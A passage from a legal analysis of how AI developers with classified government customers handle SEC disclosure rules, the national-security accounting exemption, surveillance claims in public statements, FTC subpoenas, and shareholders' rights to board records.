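| Rule 24b-2 | Confidential business information in SEC filings | The company, by a written objection to publication | The duty to give the information to the SEC |

Rules 0-6 and 171, both titled *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibit companies from including classified information in their filings. Rule 0-6 covers reports and proxy statements, and Rule 171 covers prospectuses. A company must send the material to the responsible agency before filing. If it leaves something out, it must file a statement from the agency that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. The company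 may rely on that statement, but it cannot decide for itself that a contract is too sensitive to mention.

If a developer has a classified dispute with an intelligence agency, Rule 0-6 requires it to omit the classified details but does not allow it to say that it has no disputes with government customers. It could avoid the subject or describe the dispute in words the agency has approved. It should also remove any reassuring sentence that the dispute has made untrue, even if it cannot explain the change.

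The Securities Exchange Act normally requires listed companies to keep accurate accounts and maintain internal accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3), as set out in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, lifts those duties for someone cooperating with the head of a national security agency on a "specific, written directive". The exemption's text is less alarming than its reputation. The directive must describe the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing. Every October 1, the agency head must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of the directives in force during the previous year.

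An agency head needs authority from the president to grant this exemption. The president assigned the power to give that authority to the director of national intelligence in May 2006, according to the Federal Register's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). The current director, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Procurement officers cannot grant the exemption, and secret work alone does not entitle a company to it.

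A directive might let an AI company record an intelligence agency's payments under a neutral name, but it would not excuse a misleading prospectus, and it has little to do with logs of how an agency uses a model. *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), an early draft of the exemption, would have applied only where ordinary record-keeping was likely to reveal classified information. It also stated that companies should not be able to use the exemption to hide illegal activity. Congress did not keep the explicit limit to classified information. But the draft would also have lifted proposed bans on making false entries and misleading accountants, and the final exemption does not mention those bans. The yearly summaries go to the intelligence committees, so investors have no reliable way to learn whether any AI company has received a directive.

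Rule 24b-2 (*Nondisclosure of information filed with the Commission and with any exchange*, in the Code of Federal Regulations) lets a company object in writing to the publication of something it files. The rule is for ordinary business secrets, such as prices. It is unsuitable for classified contracts because the SEC still receives the information.

### A promise the company cannot check

A company that says "Our model is not used for mass surveillance" is making a factual claim about what its customers do. If the model runs on a network that the company cannot see into, nobody at the company knows whether the claim is true. Readers may also disagree about what "mass surveillance" means. OpenAI's narrow definition of July 2026, for example, leaves out surveillance that is authorized and constrained.

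Adding "we believe" to a statement gives a company only limited protection. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. Justice Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says it believes no agency misuses its model, but has no access to any logs, is in much the same position.

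| Wording | When a company could support it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is not used for mass surveillance." | Only if it can check every deployment | It presents an assumption as a fact |
| "We believe no customer uses our model for mass surveillance." | If it has made inquiries that justify the belief | Readers will assume the company has some way of checking |
| "We have found no evidence of mass surveillance." | If it also explains where it looked | The company may not have had access to the relevant systems |
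| "We prohibit mass surveillance." | If every government contract contains the ban | A customer may have an exception, or a platform partner may have left out the ban |
| "Our contracts prohibit intentional mass surveillance of Americans. We cannot monitor use on some classified networks, and we rely on those customers to comply." | If the signed contracts match the description | It could hide important exceptions or known complaints |

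Anthropic could support most of its public statements during the dispute. Amodei wrote in February that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons had never been part of the company's contracts with the Pentagon, which it could confirm by reading them. Anthropic also promised that no pressure would "change our position" on either use. Neither statement describes what the Pentagon did with Claude, though a casual reader could easily think otherwise. OpenAI made a stronger claim when it wrote that its arrangements let it "independently verify" compliance with its red lines. This claim is more useful to the public if it is accurate, but riskier for the company if its cleared staff see less than it implies.

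Investors who sue over a broken promise must also show that the promise was material. Courts often dismiss vague statements about a company's ethics as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. A specific denial of defense work is harder to dismiss, particularly after some users boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The law protects customers differently from investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers. Under a policy dating from 1984, it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC could therefore challenge an unsupported promise about surveillance without proving that any surveillance took place.

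In October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The investigation began that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

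None of this indicates that the FTC is investigating defense work, and a subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic listed the inquiry in its filing alongside its other disputes with Washington, which could lead readers to see it as retaliation. But the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, which did reach a deal with the Pentagon. That is evidence against retaliation, though it does not establish the agency's motives.

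Boards should prepare for questions about military use. In a privacy statement written for ordinary customers, a company may promise more than its government contracts support. Someone outside the marketing department should check each public claim about surveillance against the signed contracts and the company's evidence.

### How shareholders can get board records

Shareholders who suspect that a board ignored misuse can ask for its records before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute gives them this right if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They also need some credible evidence of wrongdoing. A detailed news report about an agency's use of a model might be enough, but a general dislike of military work would not.

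Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The law limits shareholders mainly to formal documents: the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received in connection with their decisions, financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The company can require confidentiality and black out unrelated passages.

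Company emails are now much harder for shareholders to get. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a Palantir shareholder obtain emails because the company had conducted relevant business informally. Under the amended law, a court can order a company to produce substitutes if formal records such as minutes do not exist. Otherwise, shareholders must show a compelling need for additional records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. If Anthropic's directors had discussed Hegseth's ultimatum by text message and recorded only a one-line approval, a shareholder might get the approval but not the messages.

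SpaceX's shareholders have even less access. Texas amended its law in 2025 to exclude emails and text messages from inspection unless the message itself carries out a corporate action.

These limits make minutes more important to both sides. The Blue Bell shareholders built their case on minutes that barely mentioned food safety. Boeing's directors failed to get the first lawsuit over the 737 MAX dismissed but succeeded with the second, in 2026, partly because the board by then discussed airplane safety at every meeting. If there is no record of a discussion, a judge can treat that as a sign that it never happened. Minutes about a defense contract should therefore show which terms the directors read, what they asked about the company's ability to detect misuse, and what they decided. They do not need to include everything that was said, and a lawyer's advice can go in a separate privileged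 document.

Classification would keep shareholders from learning much of what they most want to know, including which unit used the model, on whom, and under what legal authority. Section 220 is state law, so it cannot make a company release federal secrets. If the agency agrees, however, the ordinary minutes can record that a classified discussion took place. They might state that the committee met for 90 minutes, that two independent directors and a cleared lawyer attended, and that the committee recommended giving a customer notice of a suspected breach. A shareholder could then tell that the directors had responded to a warning, though not whether the response was adequate.

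The agency may refuse to release even that much. If shareholders sue, the government can also assert the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when its release would endanger national security. Shareholders with a good claim could lose because of the privilege, and it could also stop directors from using their classified notes to prove that they had acted.
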